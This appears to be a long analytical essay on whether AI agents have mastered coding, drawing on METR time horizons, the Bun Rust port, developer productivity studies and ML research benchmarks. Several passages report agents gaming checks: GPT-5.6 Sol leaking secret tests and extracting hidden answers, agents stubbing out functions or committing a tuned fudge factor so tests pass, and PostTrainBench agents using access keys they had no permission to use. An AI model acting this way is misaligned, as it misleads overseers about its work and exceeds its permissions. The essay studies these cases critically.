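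For models up to late 2025, passing tests is a poor guide to whether AI has achieved coding supremacy in the broad sense. Newer models may well do better with maintainers, and repeating this study with them would be more informative than another gain of a few points on a benchmark.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark doesn't indicate how hard the tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. The paper's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them all.

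METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is the slope, the curve gives the probability of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

This is the logistic regression on the logarithm of task time that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, written slightly more simply. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. A larger *k* means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

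Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, makes a good example. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. Taking 16 hours as exact for the moment, the slope follows from the 80% horizon:

1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (3.1/16)ᵏ must equal 1/4.
2. Taking logarithms, *k* = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1) = 1.386/1.641, or about 0.845.
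3. For a 40-hour task, *t*/*h* is 2.5, and 2.5 to the power 0.845 is about 2.17.
4. The probability of success is therefore 1/(1 + 2.17), or about 32%.

By this curve, the model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person a full working week, 64% of eight-hour tasks, and 91% of one-hour tasks.

But 16 hours is a lower bound. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above that length are unreliable with the existing tasks. There is also some doubt about the 80% horizon, which is 4 hours in Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The answer for a 40-hour task depends on both numbers:

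| 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Slope *k* | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 hours | 16 hours | 0.845 | 32% |
| 3.1 hours | 24 hours | 0.677 | 41% |
| 4 hours | 16 hours | 1 | 29% |

These estimates extrapolate to tasks longer than METR can reliably measure, so they are weak evidence. They do show that a model with a 50% horizon of two working days could still fail most week-long tasks.

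### How much the horizons can show

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, but few of its tasks are still too hard for the best models. In January 2026, it had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). This made the results for later models very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026). David Rein of METR warned readers to take its staff seriously when they call a measurement extremely noisy.

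The trend is more reliable than any single figure. In METR's first dataset, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has grown faster since. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By early March, Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either.

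METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly in a straight line elsewhere. The jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

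This makes the later part of the trend more impressive than the earlier part. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so much of that tenfold gain came in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. The later increase from 40 minutes to several hours was more difficult and took less time. Fithian's result also makes it risky to use the curve to estimate horizons at high reliability. Mythos Preview's curve implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, which is in the same range, where small changes in difficulty correspond to large changes in task length. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

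A horizon also doesn't directly compare a model with engineers. METR averages the times of only the people who finished a task, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours isn't necessarily half as good as people on 16-hour tasks, because people may fail many of them too. The horizon also doesn't measure agents' speed, and they are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AtCoder finals are much closer to a direct comparison, and they strongly support the narrow reading, but only for short, fully specified problems.

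METR's professionals are also new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer who has to learn things that a regular member of the team already knows. Naam estimates that someone who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. If an expert needs two hours for a task that takes a newcomer 16, then a 16-hour horizon is much weaker evidence that an agent could replace the expert. METR itself says that even a long horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have results that a program can't score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

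The success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures. A manager who can recognize in advance the tasks it always completes will get more value from such an agent than from one that fails at random, but an engineer still has to do or check the remaining tasks.

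### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

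| How the analysis treats cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | — |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6. The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

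METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions after their review.

The usual method is right for anyone who wants to know what the agent will deliver. An agent that passes a test by stealing the answer key hasn't done the job, and a customer's task wouldn't come with an answer key. For anyone who wants to know what the model is capable of, 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

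So far, cheating has mostly caused trouble for the people who run benchmarks. It also weakens the broad claim of coding supremacy, because part of an engineer's job is to meet requirements even when the tests capture them poorly. An agent that looks for ways to pass the tests without meeting the requirements needs supervision, however well it programs.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

Some forecasters have extrapolated past the 16-hour limit. Naam describes one estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index of its models' abilities to infer that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks such estimates badly overstate what agents can do in real work, citing OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's use of AI. These estimates also assume that the relationship between a general index and task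 length holds in a range where nobody has tested it.

METR has changed the tasks it uses to test models. In September, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a machine-learning speed competition and a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update to METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

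In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems that METR's researchers could use. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long asked for less tidy tests, said he wasn't surprised.

The evaluation task is close to the everyday work of METR's staff, so they are unusually well qualified to grade it, though they may also have strong preferences about how to do it. A good evaluation needs working code, which current agents can usually write, and a good idea of what is worth measuring. If the code was sound but the ideas were poor, the result is evidence against the broad reading, which includes deciding what to build. It would also fit the verifiability explanation for why agents fall short in science.

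## Coding agents in real projects

Benchmark tasks come with instructions and an automatic score, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. Agents in companies and laboratories work on software that people depend on, so their results there are better evidence about the broad reading of coding supremacy. But those results are harder to interpret, because people choose which jobs to give the agents, help them, and are more likely to write about the jobs that went well.

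### The Bun port

The largest well-documented job is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner created Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days (Lichtenberg's article wrongly said six). Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

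He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude at work at once:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, and not the first agent's reasoning.
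3. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up.
4. The agents ran Bun's tests and fixed what failed. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.
5. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms.

The agents needed a lot of supervision. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, they were overwriting one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they substituted empty functions for the ones that wouldn't compile. He mostly dealt with such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than the code, and he spent most of the 11 days watching their output for more problems.

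The existing tests made all this possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they check what Bun does regardless of the language Bun itself is written in. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. The old program also served as a complete specification for the new one. The agents could therefore work much as a model does in training, by trying something, running the tests and trying again.

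In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the method if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests and plenty of money. Bun's port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That is only a guess, but the agents would still have been much faster even if it is far off.

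### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner had counted 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. His team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs whatever code a programmer puts inside an `assert` check, but Rust removes the contents of a `debug_assert!` from the version that users get. One `debug_assert!` contained a necessary step, so a feature that updates web pages during editing stopped working in some projects.

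Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of Rust that people haven't reviewed. Sumner says he read a lot of it, but he clearly didn't read it all. The 19 regressions show that Kelley is right about new mistakes. His objection is weaker for the old memory bugs, because Rust's compiler checks for those whether or not a test does, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have relaxed its checks. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested one of the old leaks. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds of the test, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Kelley concedes that the technology managed the port, which he hadn't thought it could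 do.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a more serious charge: that the team altered some tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out altering them. Some alterations may have been legitimate. One test required Bun to give an error on very deeply nested input, and the Rust version failed because it handled the input correctly.

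The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Just before then, Piirainen, a longtime user, complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about a string of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. The release also contained many new features, so the port can't be blamed for all of the delay, but the "11 days" figure covers only the time to pass the tests, not the time to ship.

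Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 label at least 13 of the bugs fixed as regressions from 1.4.0, including web requests that timed out too early. The notes don't identify which regressions came from the port and which from the new features. On 10 October, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues, but that count doesn't separate the port's bugs from older ones. The Rust version is in wide use. Willison looked inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

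The Bun port largely worked, which is strong evidence that agents can finish a huge job when the specification is exact and the tests are thorough. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages to new languages within a month, and gives Bun as one of two examples. That suggests Bun wasn't a fluke, although the company chose which migrations to describe. However, a port is an unusually favourable case for an agent, because most software work involves deciding what the program should do.

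### More code than finished software

Studies of many developers don't rely on a single impressive project. The largest, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combines the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. The economists followed developers before and after they adopted AI tools and compared them with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

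Much less of the added coding activity reached users. The 180% gain in commits came with a 50% gain in projects and only a 30% gain in releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that people still do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and that AI can't easily substitute for those people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simple example shows how strong a brake this is. Let *A* be the work AI does and *H* the work people do, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output *Y* satisfies

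1/*Y*³ = ½(1/*A*³ + 1/*H*³)

If *A* rises by 180% to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises to only 1.24, and even unlimited AI work would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but under this model further improvement in coding agents would add almost nothing until AI also took over some of the human steps or people did more of them.

The figures may diverge for other reasons too. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which adds commits without adding software. People may adopt an agent just as they begin a busy project, and matching them with similar developers won't fully correct for that. Releases may catch up later. Total app usage is especially hard to increase because users have limited time, and a better app may simply replace a worse one. Some of the new software may be useful to its maker but never appear in a marketplace. The study therefore doesn't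 show that the extra code is worthless, though a threefold increase in commits clearly isn't a threefold increase in useful software.

### Who reviews the code

Code review is one of the steps people still do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

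The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that undo an earlier change became more common, but they grew more slowly than pull requests in general (1.4 times against 1.8 times per developer, by the study's estimate). This is mildly reassuring about code quality, although a company that checks less may also notice fewer mistakes. When people reviewed AI-written changes, these took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-written changes may have been harder, which could explain the difference.

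Public projects show a similar decline in review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share without human oversight is lower, perhaps much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organizations with AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

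Under the broad reading, an AI system would also need to be able to do this reviewing. The company in the first study already relies on automated reviewers for much of it, but nobody there tested whether they catch the same problems that people do.

### METR's experiment

Unlike these studies, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* was a randomized trial. In early 2025, sixteen developers gave METR 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

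The models were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is now out of date. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed matters more today, because much of the testimony that AI has mastered coding consists of engineers' impressions of how fast they work.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. It estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI may well have helped most on those tasks, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit. Randomized trials of a tool get harder to run as it becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR said in February 2026 that it would change the design, and that AI was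 probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

### What a share of code measures

AI companies often quote the share of their own code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. The share has grown since. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is probably much lower elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits* found signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covers, though an engineer who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace.

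These shares show how much of the code AI wrote, but not who decided what the program should do, noticed that the first attempt was wrong or accepted the final one. Claude wrote nearly all of Bun's million lines of Rust, but Sumner still planned the work, watched it and repaired the process when it broke. An engineer who specifies every function in detail and one who leaves an agent alone for a week could both report a share of 100%.

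AI's share of the code also depends on how wordy the agent is. If an engineer writes 20 lines of a program and an agent writes 80, AI's share is 80%. If the agent takes 180 lines to do the same thing, its share rises to 90% even though the program is worse. A better measure of autonomy would be how often someone had to correct the agent, and on what.

### Research software

Scientific programs are a useful test of coding agents because they can run without errors and still give a wrong answer about nature. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarizes a field report from OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology, that used agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Many scientific programs were written to support one paper and have had little maintenance since.

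Some of the speed gains were very large. RustQC combines 15 tools for checking the quality of genetic data, and it cut the running time on one large dataset from 15 hours 34 minutes to about 15 minutes. HelixForge, which makes synthetic genomic data on graphics processors, ran almost 60 times faster than an established tool in one test.

Another project, rustar-aligner, is a Rust version of STAR, a program that works out where in a genome short fragments of genetic sequence came from. The team ran both programs on 10,000 fragments from yeast, and the results matched for more than 99.8% of them. Modern experiments can involve tens of millions of fragments, however, and a mismatch rate of 0.185% would affect about 55,000 out of 30 million. Yeast is also a fairly easy case, because few of its genes have the interruptions that make human sequences hard to place. The test also used STAR as the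 standard, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that both programs share.

The mistakes in bayesm, a statistics package, were harder to see. In the first version of one method, the agent inverted a control parameter, so the program used 1/*x* instead of *x*. Earlier comparisons with the original had missed a separate bug. To find it, researchers had to know about another check and decide it was worth running. They created thousands of artificial datasets from known values and looked at where each true value fell within the range of the program's estimates. The true values should have been spread evenly across that range, but they weren't.

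In all eight projects, people set the goals and decided what would count as correct, and agents did the implementation. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work. People also had to find someone to maintain the resulting software. The developer of FastQC, one of the tools RustQC replaces, declined to adopt the Rust version, so the team added the improvements to his original Java program, which became three times faster.

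The field report relies on participants' own accounts of completed projects, which aren't a representative sample, so it can't show how often such projects fail. OpenAI also sells one of the agents. The division of labour was partly a choice, so the report doesn't establish what agents would have done with more freedom. *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) has the same limitation, because agents wrote and ran the code for a measurement while physicists deliberately kept the decisions about physics for themselves.

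### Nguyen's cosmology module

*Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a more detailed record of Claude Code building a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised the agent through 57 sessions over 12 working days and tended to step in only after several sessions without progress. The agent could compare its output with CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation, so this project too was partly a translation. The finished module has about 2,100 lines and mostly agrees with CLASS-PT to within 1%.

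Nguyen documented 15 issues and says that the agent resolved ten alone, two faster with his help, and three only because he intervened. His issue-by-issue list marks 11 as autonomous, but one was a bad fix that he later threw out and another changed how a test measures error. That leaves nine real repairs, slightly fewer than he claims. Most of them corrected mistakes in copying formulas, arranging matrices or handling units. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent traced it back through the intermediate results.

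The worst failure took up 33 of the 57 sessions. CLASS-PT contains two versions of a calculation, and the agent had copied the simpler one, which made six of the nine outputs wrong by between 8% and 86%. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and the motion of matter has since blurred this pattern. The simpler version treats the blurring as the same in every direction, but in the maps that astronomers make, it depends on the direction of view. The agent kept adjusting coefficients, but each change improved one output and made another worse, because no set of coefficients could have fixed them all.

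Nguyen told the agent that its whole design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider. It reaffirmed the design and went back to adjusting coefficients. He then explained that the blurring depends on direction and proposed a new design, which the agent built in a single session. Errors fell to between 1% and 2%. The agent had already found the more complicated version in CLASS-PT by itself during the first sessions but hadn't recognized that it was relevant.

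Two outputs were still slightly off. The agent tried different values for a multiplier in one formula, found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1%, and committed the change. Every test passed, but 0.27 has no basis in the theory. It worked for the one set of cosmological parameters in the main test and would have given wrong predictions for others. Nguyen's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent apparently didn't regard this as one. When he asked where the number came from, the agent confirmed that it appeared in neither CLASS-PT nor any derivation. The correct fix took three lines and needed no tuned number.

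This failure differs in kind from Bun's regressions. People who use Bun mostly want it to behave as it did before, and more tests of its behaviour would have caught the 19 mistakes. More tests would have helped Nguyen too, if they had covered other cosmologies at the right moment, but he rejected 0.27 because he knew what a number in that formula ought to mean. Some of the coding in a scientific project evidently can't be done well without understanding the science, so the claim's distinction between coding and science is less clear than it looks.

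The case is also weak evidence against the elicitation explanation, since a general prompt to think again failed and a hint with physics in it succeeded. But Nguyen tried only one such general prompt, on one agent. He also concludes that his system of supervision mattered more than the model's ability, which the case can't establish because he didn't try another system or compare models. The log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the credit is based partly on his memory. And because he intervened only when the agent was stuck, the case doesn't show how often his advice would have made things worse. He suggests a better experiment in which many stuck agents would each get a general prompt to reconsider, a relevant concept, or a pointer to the right part of the code.

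## Research tasks with an automatic score

Nguyen's agent was mostly translating an existing calculation. Some tests require more than that, but less than open research. Someone supplies a goal and a metric, and the agent has to find the method. In the school example, the town might ask for the program that best predicts next month's absences from this month's registers, and a second program could score every attempt. If verifiability explains the gap between coding and science, agents should do well on these tests.

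### Reproduction, competitions and timed experts

In the least demanding tests, models reproduce results that someone has already found. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a paper's code and data and reruns the analysis to check whether it gets the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score. Models are graded against the published results, so there is no human score to beat. PaperBench is harder because agents get no working code for its 20 papers. Zhu and colleagues reported very low scores for running the code and matching the results, but those scores came from a 2024 model and are now out of date.

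*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictor from a dataset, and compares the agents' results with the public leaderboards. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests, though that score is now out of date. *FML-bench* (2025) objects that the contests emphasize managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. A medal could therefore reflect careful engineering more than a good idea.

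*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that RE-Bench gives agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits. The limits matter because an agent that quickly tries many ideas could be ahead after an hour and behind after a week. A claim that AI "beats experts" at research engineering therefore means little unless it includes how long each side had.

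### One search loop

Most agents that do well on such tasks use some version of hill-climbing, which means making a change and keeping it if the score improves. The NanoGPT speedrun is a simple example. NanoGPT is a program for training small language models, and in the speedrun people compete to train a model to a fixed quality in the least time. An agent could enter by repeatedly changing the program and keeping each change that shortens the time.

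1. It starts with the fastest training program so far and a log of earlier attempts.
2. It proposes a change, such as a different schedule for how strongly each batch of text adjusts the model.
3. The harness runs the new program and stops the clock when the model reaches the required quality.
4. If the program crashes, the agent gets a few chances to fix it.
5. If the program is faster than the old one, it becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent discards the change and records the failure in the log.
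6. The loop starts again.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses an evolutionary version of this loop, keeping a population of programs instead of only the best one while a language model writes variations on them. Kirgis and colleagues list AlphaEvolve's reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks, and a 2026 result in which agents from the company Prime Intellect beat its human baseline on the speedrun. Such comparisons depend on details like hardware, so *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce past records, reran every human record on the agents' machines.

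Step 5 can go wrong because measurements are noisy. Suppose an agent tries 150 changes that have no effect, and training times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1%. The luckiest run will typically look more than 2.5% faster than average, and the loop will keep a worthless change. Repeating the promising runs, or scoring them on a test that the agent hasn't been trying to improve, catches most of these mistakes.

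### Training small models

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor to raise the model's score on a benchmark. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They could use any training method, but they couldn't train on the test questions, change the scoring or submit a different model. Each agent worked on all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects from arithmetic to health advice.

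In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short Python functions. The base model scored 0%. Opus gathered about 203,000 examples and started training that would have taken nearly 15 hours, but it timed out after almost six. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing-file problem and reached 28.7%. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. Opus recovered well, but a better estimate of the training time at the start would have saved more than half of its time.

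The human baseline is the official version of each model, post-trained by its developers. The table gives each system's average score over all 28 combinations and the share of the gap between base and official models that it closed. The March score is from Rank and colleagues, and the newer ones are from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026).

| Who did the post-training | Score | Share of the gap closed |
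| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, March 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

The March result was less impressive than it looks. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1, and the best agent scored only about five points higher after ten hours of work. The November scores are much harder to dismiss. Under the benchmark's weights, competition mathematics accounts for about a third of the remaining gap between TrainExplorer and the developers, and creative writing for about a quarter.

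The comparison with developers is unfair to both sides. Official post-training takes thousands of hours of processor time, but it has to produce a general assistant. An agent only has to improve one benchmark, even if that ruins the model for everything else. This narrower goal probably explains why agents already beat developers at function calling (writing correct requests to other programs), where GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 94% and the official ones 85%.

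TrainExplorer is also some of the best evidence for the elicitation explanation. The same model, GLM-5.2, scored 7.3 points more in this scaffold than in Claude Code. TrainExplorer first selects candidate strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. Both are basic research habits that the model evidently didn't apply well without help. In Claude Code, the agents rarely left their first strategy. But the library covers the same areas as the benchmark, so the scaffold supplies expertise as well as good habits. In a test on one base model, removing the planning stage that uses the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the one-change rule lowered it by about 3.5. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by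 giving the agent's work more structure.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, and generating data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. If the judge, which is another model, detects cheating in a run, that run gets only the base model's score.

### Inventing a method

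An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by applying known techniques. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to isolate the ability to invent new ones. Each of its 140 tasks lets the agent edit one part of a machine-learning system, such as its training objective, and locks the rest. The agent can't win by making the model bigger, and the benchmark tests every method in at least three settings. The agent also sees at least three strong human methods, so recalling a known method is unlikely to be enough.

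The worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. For metrics with no upper limit, let *r* be the agent's improvement over the worst method, divided by the best method's improvement. The score is then

*s* = 100 × (3ʳ − 1) / (3ʳ + 1)

A method that matches the best one (*r* = 1) scores 50, and a method that improves twice as much (*r* = 2) scores 80. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the scores across settings, so a method that scores zero in one setting scores zero overall.

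Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent, scoring 36.0. The best human methods averaged 42.6, short of 50 because different methods win in different settings. Opus beat the human methods in two of 12 areas, robotics and optimization. Its score is respectable, since the agents could test their ideas only three times, whereas the human methods were the best that a whole field had produced. Experts who read the submissions were less impressed, because they mostly found recombinations of methods the agents had seen. When an idea was truly new, the agent usually gave no reason why it should help.

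Lyu and colleagues also let the agents decide how to use their computing budget on five language-model tasks. An agent could run many trials on small models or a few on large ones. Four of the five agents did worse with this freedom. The tasks were scored automatically, so choosing informative experiments remains difficult even when a program can check the outcome. This counts against the view that AI is better at coding than science only because code is easier to check.

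These results date from May 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reasonably argues that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The best PostTrainBench score rose by about two-thirds between March and November, so newer agents may well be better at inventing methods too.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

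The size of the speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't translate to real training. The comparisons between models and with people are more informative, since they all use the same starting code. But the human figure is only the time a person takes to reach a 4x speedup, so we don't know how far that person would get in a month. The results are strong evidence that Claude is better than people at a short optimization task, which is close to the narrow reading of coding supremacy.

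Another Anthropic project is closer to research. In April 2026, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

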